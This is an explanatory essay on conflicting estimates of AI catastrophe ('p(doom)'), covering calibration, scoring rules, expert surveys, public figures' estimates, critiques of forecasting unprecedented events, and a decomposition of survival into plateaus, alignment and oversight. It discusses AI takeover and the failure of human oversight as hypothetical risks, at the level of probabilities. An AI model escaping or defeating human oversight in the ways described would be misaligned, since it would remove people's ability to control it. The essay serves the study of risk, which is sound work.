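# Choosing among conflicting estimates of AI catastrophe: p(doom), Pascal-style reasoning and the pooling of forecasts

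## What does a p(doom) number say, and when do two numbers conflict?

People who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) often give a percentage for the chance that it will lead to human extinction or a disaster on a similar scale. This percentage is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Publicly stated estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from a small fraction of 1% to 99.99%. The gap matters because governments, companies and donors have to decide how much to give up for safety, and a precaution that seems reasonable at 20% can seem absurd at 0.01%.

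Before asking whether the stakes are so high that we needn't choose between p(doom) estimates, it helps to know what the estimates mean and whether they conflict at all. According to one argument, the choice is unnecessary because even a tiny chance of losing all of humanity justifies almost any precaution. This resembles the wager of Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, who argued that the infinite reward of heaven makes belief in God the better bet, however doubtful God's existence.

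The term p(doom) spread beyond specialists in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused the leading AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's team for alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue what people intend), publicly backed Coxon and gave a probability estimate.

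### Credence, calibration and expected value

A p(doom) is a credence, a degree of belief given as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow would think 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Two people can look at the same sky and hold different credences because they know different things or weigh them differently.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. If she gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred mornings, it should rain on about seventy of those days. Forecasts can be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

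A proper scoring rule scores forecasts so that stating one's true credence gives the best expected score. The best known is the Brier score, a penalty of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster's true credence in rain is 0.7. If she says 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% raises it to 0.30, and hedging at 50% raises it to 0.25. In general, with a true credence q, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q.

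Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a 1-in-100 chance of a $500 prize has an expected value of $5. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses the same calculation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* to estimate that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, which is 0.001 times a world population of more than eight billion. That figure is correct only if "0.1%" means a tenth of a percentage point. Cutting a 10% risk by a thousandth of itself would save a tenth as many lives in expectation.

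### The public estimates

Hubinger's post put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (quoted in Harford, *The problem with P(doom)*, 2026). A year earlier, on 17 September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei told a conference in Washington that there was a "25% chance that things go really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). Elon Musk has given a figure as high as 20%.

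Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, favors 10% to 20%. He repeated the range on CNN in August 2026 but said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). In September he told the BBC that 10% seemed reasonable and that it would be silly to say only 1%, but he again warned that nobody knows how to make the estimate, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *“AI教父”辛顿*).

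Scribner lists the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, is near the bottom of the range. He also calls every figure a wild guess, but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That comparison gives no percentage, but in a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton named LeCun as his example of the people who think the chance is below 1%. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, gives no number and wants fewer of them. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he called predictions of AI doom "hurtful". He also complains that the figures have no science behind them, but that doesn't determine whether they conflict.

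Most of these people were answering an interviewer or writing a post. In contrast, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same panel repeatedly over three years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and grade forecasts, runs it. The panel includes experts (computer scientists, people in industry, economists and staff of policy think tanks), superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-range questions, usually about world affairs) and members of the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) has answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

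The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines this as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. Panelists estimated the probability that AI would directly cause such a catastrophe, then estimated it again under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' estimates for 2030, 2050 and 2100 without assuming either scenario.

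| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the step from slow to rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That holds for 2050 and 2100; for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. For a catastrophe on the same scale from any cause, the median expert gave 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, and 15% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The institute also computed, for each panelist, how much of the total risk came from AI. The median expert put that share at about two thirds in the rapid world and roughly 30% in the slow one. (A group of AI models that the institute put a similar question to in September 2026 came out higher than the experts, at 6% by 2050.)

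These are medians, so half of the experts gave higher answers and half gave lower ones. Someone whose estimate is far from the median may still be close to what some experts on the panel answered.

### What it takes for two numbers to conflict

Someone can consistently give a 20% chance of rain on Saturday and a 60% chance of rain at some point that week. Likewise, two estimates of AI catastrophe conflict only if one person could not hold both without breaking the rules of probability. A few of those rules are enough to check most pairs of estimates.

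If every way for event A to happen is also a way for event B to happen, A cannot be more probable than B. Extinction therefore cannot be more probable than the death of a tenth of humanity. For the same reason a later deadline can never lower a probability. And an overall probability is a weighted average of the probabilities under each condition. Writing D for the disaster, C for the condition and a vertical bar for "given", this is

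P(D) = P(C) × P(D | C) + P(not C) × P(D | not C),

so P(D) has to lie somewhere between the two conditional figures. The LEAP medians for 2050 behave this way: 2% lies between 1% and 5%. A single person who held those three numbers, and who thought progress had to be either slow or rapid in the survey's sense, would be giving rapid progress a probability of 25%. (The medians may come from different panelists, so this is an illustration and no finding about the panel.)

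Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments first identified superforecasters, will grade a forecast only if it specifies an objectively measurable event and a deadline. Harford points out that "set a deadline and wait" is an unsatisfactory plan when the event is everybody's death. We can compare two forecasts without waiting, as long as both specify the event and the deadline, but public discussion of p(doom) often leaves out one or both.

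### The event

Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses a distinction common among researchers between catastrophic risks, which affect about 10% or more of the world's population but allow recovery, and existential risks, which make recovery impossible. It classes extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential risks.

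LEAP's event and Grey and Segerie's existential catastrophe could each happen without the other. A pandemic that killed 15% of people and left the rest to rebuild would count for LEAP but would not be existential. If AI ran a permanent dictatorship in which hardly anyone died, that would be an existential catastrophe with too few deaths to count for LEAP. A person could therefore consistently give existential catastrophe a much higher probability than LEAP's event.

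LEAP's results show how much the choice of event can change a forecaster's answer, even when their view of AI stays the same. In the same wave, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, also by 2050, the median expert said 2%. The choice of event also matters among more severe outcomes. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters put AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2% and AI extinction at 0.38%.

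Identical numbers can also refer to different outcomes. In June 2026 the University of Queensland (2026) announced that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes if nobody acted to reduce them over the next five years. Hubinger also says "more than 10%". But in the Queensland study, "catastrophic" meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A million deaths is roughly an eight-hundredth of what LEAP's question requires, and the financial criterion requires none. An expert could therefore agree with the Queensland figure and think Hubinger's far too high.

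The event a p(doom) number refers to can also change as people retell it, as happened with Amodei's 25%. When Jim VandeHei, the head of Axios, asked for his p(doom), Amodei said he really hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". The Axios report includes no deadline and no mention by Amodei of extinction. A year later the Forecasting Research Institute linked to that report and wrote that Amodei "has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took "badly" to mean anything large enough to threaten societal systems, including badly misused AI. Windows Central's headline gave a 25% chance that AI threatens jobs, but the text below it described AI as "dooming us all".

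The institute's reading has some support, because the question was about p(doom), which Axios explains as the probability that AI destroys humanity, and Amodei answered it. But his two figures add up to 100%, so they don't allow for a future that is merely disappointing. If he meant them literally, "badly" has to cover everything short of a very good outcome. More likely he was speaking loosely, in which case extinction is only one possible meaning of "badly", and a narrow one.

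This difference determines whether Amodei and the experts disagree. The institute set its version of Amodei's estimate beside the experts' 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, as evidence that forecasts "vary wildly". A 25% chance of extinction within a few decades would contradict an expert who gives 5% to a much milder event by 2100. But what Amodei actually said doesn't, because someone could agree with both him and the panel by giving 4% to mass death this century and 21% to a lasting tyranny or a loss of control that leaves most people alive.

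Hinton has given the same range, 10% to 20%, for different events. In an interview that Fortune reported, it was the chance that AI systems "will take over". In the interview that The Singju Post transcribed, it was the chance that "they'll wipe us out". In the *Guardian* in October 2026, it was the chance of human extinction in the coming decades, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). Taken as exact credences, these would imply that an AI takeover almost certainly kills everyone. Hinton's reply to Huang in the *Guardian* suggests a simpler explanation. He said he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. He compared it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. On that account, the range means "far too likely to ignore", which applies equally to takeover and extinction.

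### The deadline

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later restates it as a chance that AI will destroy humanity "by 2030". A decade from September 2026 runs to September 2036, while the end of 2030 is only a little over four years away. The slip is easy to make because Coxon's post, as 凤凰网 rendered it, did refer to the end of this decade. The 凤凰网 article made the opposite mistake and credited Hubinger's figure to Coxon.

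How much that matters depends on how the risk spreads over time. If the yearly risk h is constant, the probability of disaster within T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Ten percent over ten years then means about 1.05% a year, or about 4% over four years. Ten percent over four years implies about 23% over ten, more than double the first estimate. But few people think the yearly risk is constant, since most of the danger lies with systems that do not exist yet. Someone who gives 10% over ten years and expects the yearly risk to rise would put even less than 4% on the first four.

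Hinton's time frame has also changed. He told the BBC in September 2026 that he used to think the disaster was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten years or less. In October he went back to "the coming decades". If the 10% stays the same while the period shrinks from forty years to ten, the implied yearly risk rises fourfold, but a reader who follows only the headline number would see no change.

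The date of an estimate also matters. Amodei spoke in September 2025, LEAP's panel answered by 10 June 2026, and Hubinger wrote in September 2026. Axios notes that AI systems made large leaps in autonomy and cyber capability in the year before Hubinger's post. An expert who said 2% in June could have given a different number by autumn without contradicting herself.

### The condition

Paul Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026. He wrote that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything) if they build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could die if they lose control. Axios quotes this next to the p(doom) figures, but both claims are conditional, and Christiano gives no probability that people will build superintelligence without more robust alignment.

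The probability of the condition can make a large difference. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that companies will build superintelligence with today's methods, an 80% chance of disaster if they do, and a 1% chance of disaster if they don't. Her overall probability of disaster is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 9%. She could truthfully say "80%" in one talk and "9%" in another, and a newspaper could report the two figures as a disagreement between researchers.

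The condition most often left unstated is what precautions people will take. People who mean to warn often describe what happens if nobody changes course, while a forecaster who wants a good score has to allow for the world's reaction. In the University of Queensland study, the same experts judged the same risks over five years under both conditions, and the number of risks above the 10% line fell from 18 to 5 when they assumed that people would adopt pragmatic mitigations. LEAP's figures without a scenario already include whatever precautions the panelists expect. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some panelists wrote that they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill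 a tenth of humanity. Hubinger's post states no condition, so the natural reading is that his figure is also for the world as he expects it to go.

### The form of the question

People's estimates can also depend on how they are asked. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave their answers as percentages. Their median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the institute showed them ten examples of probabilities, including the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and the 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. It then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median for AI-caused extinction dropped to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

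The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which affected the answers. The format may matter because people rarely write a percentage far below 1, and the examples may matter because people who have just read about lightning have small numbers in mind. Either way, these respondents seem to have believed something like "possible but very unlikely" and turned it into a number on the spot, using whatever scale they were given. The effect is probably weaker among people who had already thought carefully about the question. An employee of the institute argued that this was true of the tournament's experts and superforecasters, but the survey did not test them, and an effect a thousand times smaller would still change the answers by a factor of 600.

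*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects among the persistent weaknesses of expert surveys, along with anchoring (the pull of any number the respondent has just seen) and selection bias in who agrees to answer. It credits LEAP with addressing some of this by surveying the same people repeatedly, which may help separate real changes of mind from noise. This helps more with trends than with levels. If a question's wording raises or lowers everyone's answers by the same factor each time, the trend is still visible but the level is wrong. A report can also misstate the wording itself. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier LEAP report after readers noticed an error in its description of how one question was framed.

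### Which of the public estimates conflict

Hubinger's estimate conflicts with the median LEAP expert's, although his is about extinction and the expert's is about the death of 10% of people. If AI kills everyone within ten years, more than 10% of those alive must die in at least one of the two five-year halves, because two losses of 10% or less would leave at least 81% of them living. Hubinger's estimate therefore implies a probability above 10% for LEAP's event by 2036, and so also by 2050, for which the median expert gives 2%. Different expectations about the speed of AI progress don't explain the whole gap, because an expert with the median answers who became certain of rapid progress would still give only 5% by 2050. Unless Hubinger expects something well beyond the survey's rapid scenario, he and that expert would disagree about how dangerous very capable AI would be even if they agreed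 on when it will arrive.

With extinction as the event, Hinton's range also conflicts with the panel's 5% by 2100, on any ordinary understanding of "the coming decades". Assumptions about the speed of AI progress could explain part of the difference, since the median expert's figure under rapid progress is 10% by 2100, the bottom of Hinton's range. Hinton's and Hubinger's statements are compatible, because a person who gave 15% to extinction within ten years and little to the years after could accept both. Amodei's statement is too broad to contradict any of the others.

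| Estimate | Event | Deadline | Condition | Real conflict with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026: more than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years (to September 2036) | None stated | LEAP's median expert |
| Amodei, September 2025: 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None stated | Nobody, as worded |
| Hinton, October 2026: 10% to 20% | Human extinction (elsewhere, AI takeover) | "The coming decades" | None stated | LEAP's median expert, less sharply if progress is rapid |
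| LEAP's median expert, May–June 2026: 2%, then 5% | AI causes the death of more than 10% of people within five years | 2050, then 2100 | None (separate figures for slow and rapid progress) | Hubinger and Hinton |

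## Can an event that has never happened have a meaningful probability?

Hubinger and LEAP's median expert disagree about an event that has no precedent. Some critics think this makes the dispute empty, because neither side has anything to base a number on. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this criticism most thoroughly in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that a one-off event can have a probability in principle, but argue that nobody has justified any particular figure for AI extinction. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for evidence before acting on it.

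Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a stricter standard than private forecasters. They don't object to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise or as a guide to private decisions. A gambler is free to ignore a tipster's unexplained odds, but a government that stops companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, owes an explanation to the people who lose by it.

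### Frequencies, theories and judgment

A forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic with past frequencies, a theory of how the event comes about, or her own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three are inadequate for human extinction caused by AI.

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have accidents. The group they choose is called a reference class. A different group gives a different answer, but for car accidents the answers might vary by only 20% or so. The choice is harder in politics. Tetlock's example is the possibility, in 2015, that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever done so, but a forecaster could have counted failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For AI extinction, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents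 with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether people can build superintelligence and whether they would lose control of it. They admit that AI extinction differs from the other cases in degree, since no event has a single correct reference class.

A good theory can make up for a lack of precedents. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable model exists for AI. Some researchers estimate when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as many computations as a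 human brain, but this assumption is much shakier than any in the asteroid calculation and has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a forecasting project Harford describes, does something a little like the asteroid calculation. Its AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI disasters of several sizes, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. We can observe the smaller disasters and may learn something from them about the larger ones. However, the same physics applies to large and small asteroids, while a superintelligence that escapes human control may have little in common with a fatal software error. Extrapolating from small AI accidents could therefore give an estimate for the largest disasters that is much too high or much too low.

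The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave AI extinction by 2100 a probability between 0.25% and 12%. Three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less, and a quarter gave numbers too close to zero to read off the graph. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other and could earn money for succeeding. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation instead of quantitative models. In one scenario, an AI cooled the planet to make its computers run faster and wiped out humanity by accident. They also don't think a forecaster's good record on other questions settles the matter, partly because such records can hardly reveal a habit of overestimating very rare events.

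They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that anyone who wants to restrict others' freedom has to justify the numbers.

### The criticism of autumn 2026

Hubinger's post revived the argument in a blunter form. Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), the software engineer Jake Gold argues that when the head of a research team gives a percentage, listeners take it to reflect expertise and evidence. Epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology during the COVID debates, he argues, but nobody has anything similar for AI extinction. He would like researchers to describe the dangers and leave out the numbers.

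Harford doubts that even an accurate number would help much. He recalls a mainframe manufacturer whose planners forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't seriously consider whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. They could have been right about total demand and still built the wrong machines. Similarly, a 10% chance of catastrophe calls for different precautions if the danger comes from terrorists using AI than if it comes from AI acting on its own. This is a good reason to ask for more than a number, but it doesn't show that the number is meaningless.

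### Which replies meet the argument

The most common reply is that people use and score probabilities for one-off events all the time. Scott Alexander, a blogger, makes this case in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), using the example of Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, giving a 17% chance that Joe Biden would be impeached. There was only one Biden presidency to forecast, but the team is well calibrated, and an oil trader who used its numbers would do better than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander suggests that anyone who denies that 17% is a real probability can give it another name and use it in exactly the same way.

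This answers people who think that a number without a frequency behind it is meaningless. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander on that point, but they doubt that skill at forecasting impeachments carries over to extinction, which this argument doesn't address. The podcast Doom Debates also misses their objection in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), when it accuses them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, the theory that treats beliefs as probabilities and updates them on evidence.

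Alexander argues that we know more about the risk from AI than we think. He says that most technologies don't destroy the world, which is a reason to start with a low probability, but that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. That's a sensible way to begin, but it rules out very little, because 0.1% and 10% are both consistent with it.

He is more convincing when he argues against using words instead of numbers. An engineer who calls a Mars landing by 2050 "unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and a space agency might want to act differently in each case. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts. But nobody would have noticed the misunderstanding if she had said only that she was optimistic, which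 is a reason to reject Gold's advice. His worry about false authority remains, but speakers can reduce the risk by saying, as Hinton does, that they are guessing.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argued that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI progress. Such checks are possible, but Narayanan and Kapoor already support forecasts of AI milestones. A good record on those forecasts would support a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk only if both kinds of question require the same skill.

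A more serious difficulty for people who refuse to name a probability is that their decisions can still imply a limit on it. Suppose a regulator could spend $1 billion on a precaution certain to prevent a $1 trillion disaster. If she cares only about expected costs and turns it down, she is acting as if the chance of disaster were below 0.1%, even if she has never estimated it.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and these don't need an estimate. But they also want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, and they say such restrictions are likely to increase the risk of extinction. That claim is also a judgment about the probability of an unprecedented event, and it has no better reference class than the estimates they criticize. They could drop the claim and rely on the principle that those who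 want restrictions must justify them, but anyone who doesn't share that principle would still need some idea of the odds. This objection weakens their policy advice but not their case that the estimates are unreliable.

Another reply is that a rough number is better than ignoring the risk, which amounts to estimating it at zero. Whether that is true depends on how rough the number is and how we score it. Under the Brier score, 10% has a lower expected penalty than 0% only if the event's real probability is above 5%, halfway between the two, so 0% does better if the real chance is one in a million. Under the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, a forecast of 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event happens, so 10% does better in expectation whenever the real probability is above zero, however small. Under either score, the reply is aimed at people who would dismiss the danger because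 nobody can measure it, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend acting as if the risk were zero.

### Building an estimate from parts

If a question is too big to judge as a whole, it may help to split it up. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do this by asking how humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years. For them, failing to survive includes extinction, a drastic long-term fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Their definition of catastrophe is broader, and their time span far longer, than in most public estimates.

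"AI Survival Stories" describes four ways humanity could survive, each with its own difficulty. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI, although the money and talent going into the field make this less likely. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research, but every country and company has a reason to continue while others stop. With alignment, extremely powerful systems exist but their goals keep them from destroying us, even though they may compete with us for resources. With oversight, people can reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy us, but they have to keep succeeding as the systems grow more capable.

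Doom requires all four to fail. Writing T, C, A and O for the failure of the technical plateau, the cultural plateau, alignment and oversight, this gives

P(doom) = P(T) × P(C | T) × P(A | T and C) × P(O | T and C and A).

If each of these probabilities is 50%, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each is 90%, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The table shows some of the paper's examples. For each way of surviving, it gives the chance of success if the ones to its left have failed.

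| Imagined person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist's chances of success are nine times the pessimist's at each step, and the pessimist's p(doom) is 6,561 times the optimist's. Smaller disagreements grow too. Two people who put every failure at 40% and 60% respectively would end up at 2.6% and 13%. For someone who is unsure and puts each chance of success between 5% and 25%, p(doom) runs from about 32% to 81%. (The paper gives 24% for the lower end, which is a slip, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316.)

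Cappelen and colleagues conclude that p(doom) is probably at least 5%. If there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus saves us, keeping p(doom) under 5% requires more than a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works in the remaining cases. They think such confidence is hard to justify, given the difficulties they describe.

This method doesn't give Narayanan and Kapoor the theory they asked for. The asteroid calculation uses measured quantities, while the four inputs here are judgments about events as unprecedented as extinction. But the method lets two people with different totals find out which inputs they disagree on. They can then argue about something more definite, such as whether an international ban could last.

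The method also tends to make p(doom) too high, because people can forget ways to survive. In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) gives the example of a world with many misaligned superhuman systems, none of which can take over because the others would stop it. The traditional method, which starts from ways AI could destroy us, tends to make p(doom) too low, because people can forget routes to disaster. Dung therefore treats the survival method as a source of upper bounds and the traditional method as a source of lower bounds. If someone's lower bound is above their upper bound, at least one of their estimates must be wrong.

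Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that their figure is much too high. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons they might not, such as illness or a babysitter who cancels. The list could miss a reason, but that is unlikely. A list of ways to survive superintelligence is more likely to be incomplete, though, because nobody has seen a civilization survive it, whereas we have all seen many people miss parties.

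### Grossi's objections

In *What are the odds?*, Marco Grossi (2025) asks where the 50% in the moderate case comes from. Grossi argues that a 50% meant to express ignorance leaves out what we do know about how the parts are connected. The best way to oversee powerful AI may well be to use other AI, but this oversight fails if alignment fails, because the overseeing AI must be aligned.

Grossi splits oversight into methods that depend on aligned AI and methods that don't, and gives them equal shares of the 50%. If alignment fails, only the second share remains, so oversight has a 25% chance of success and a 75% chance of failure. P(doom) becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%, which is 1.5 times 6.25%. He then adds a third kind of oversight, banning the research, which has also failed by this stage. Oversight's chance of success drops to a third of 50%, and p(doom) rises to about 10.4%.

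This objection doesn't refute the formula. The formula's last factor is the probability that oversight fails given that everything else has failed, so a person who has thought about the connections and still says 50% has made no mistake. Grossi's correction applies to people who enter 50% because they have no idea. They are relying on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities we have no reason to tell apart. The result then depends on how we divide up the possibilities, as Grossi's own figures show. Alexander's remark that a person with no knowledge should give AI doom 50% has the same weakness. Doom gets 50% if the options are "doom" and "no doom", but extinction gets a third if they are extinction, a lesser disaster and no disaster.

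The problem gets worse when we allow for ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding a category for them. If we give this category a 50% chance of success, p(doom) halves to about 3.1%. But if it contains four separate ways to survive, each with a 50% chance, p(doom) falls to 0.39%. Grossi sees no sensible basis for choosing between such figures, and concludes that we can probably give p(doom) only if we assume something about the unknown category.

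He uses the distinction between risk and uncertainty made by the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player faces risk, because she knows the odds. Under uncertainty the odds are unknown, or there may not be any. Uncertainty arises in the survival model partly because trying to use one protection can weaken another. Suppose an AI accident leads to a partial ban and research funding dries up, but powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself. People would then face it with outdated methods of oversight. Conditional probabilities can allow for this in principle, since the worlds in which a ban fails include those in which people tried one. But someone filling in the table has to think of it, and a government can't assume that pushing for a ban won't affect the chances that later protections will work.

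### One number or a range?

A person persuaded by these objections might still say "between 1% and 30%". This is an imprecise credence, a belief state that consists of a set of probabilities, in this case a range. She regards every number in the range as compatible with her evidence and doesn't favor any of them. This is different from a best guess of 10% with a margin of error, and from a report that experts' answers fall between 1% and 30%.

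We can see the difference by comparing AI catastrophe with drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If 40 are red, she thinks catastrophe is less likely than drawing a red ball. If 10 are red, she has no view about which is more likely. Adding an eleventh red ball doesn't give her one, whereas someone with a credence of exactly 10% in catastrophe would now consider drawing a red ball more likely.

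Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejects ranges of probabilities but describes a case that makes them attractive. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It seems unreasonable to give an exact probability, such as 54%, that the next object will be toothpaste. A faster brain or a better computer wouldn't help, because the evidence is too thin and strange to support an exact answer. The philosopher James Joyce calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". The statistician Peter Walley holds that beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little information.

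Alexander disagrees, and would give 50% to heads both on a fair coin and on a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction. He argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind it can ask. But 50% seems right because heads and tails are symmetrical for someone who doesn't know which way the coin is biased. The toothpaste case and AI extinction have no such symmetry. Ranges have a problem too, since the evidence seems to justify endpoints of 1% and 30% no better than it justifies a single number. Some defenders of ranges reply that the endpoints can also be vague.

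Adam Elga objects that imprecise credences give no acceptable guidance about what to do. Suppose a person's credence in rain tomorrow is the range from 10% to 80%, and she cares only about money. She knows she will be offered two bets, one right after the other, and that her opinion about rain won't change in between. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees her a $5 gain, so refusing both would be foolish.

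Anyone with a precise credence will avoid this mistake, because bet A is worth taking below 60% and bet B above 40%, and every probability meets at least one of those conditions. But her range includes values on both sides of each threshold, so each bet seems optional for her, and she may turn down both and forgo a certain $5. The same problem arises for a range of 1% to 30% if bet A loses $95 when the event happens and wins $15 otherwise, while bet B wins $100 when it happens and loses $10 otherwise.

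She could avoid the loss by betting according to the midpoint of her range, 45%. But then she would put an exact value of $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and if the evidence is too vague to justify an exact credence, it should not justify an exact price either. She could instead decide that once she has refused bet A, she must accept bet B. Elga replies that accepting bet B has the same consequences whether or not anyone offered her bet A earlier, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

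Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that people with imprecise credences can choose sensibly over time. Their reply has some merit, since people often have good reason to consider what they have already turned down. Others defend rules for acting on a range of probabilities, which matter when someone must decide while the estimates still conflict.

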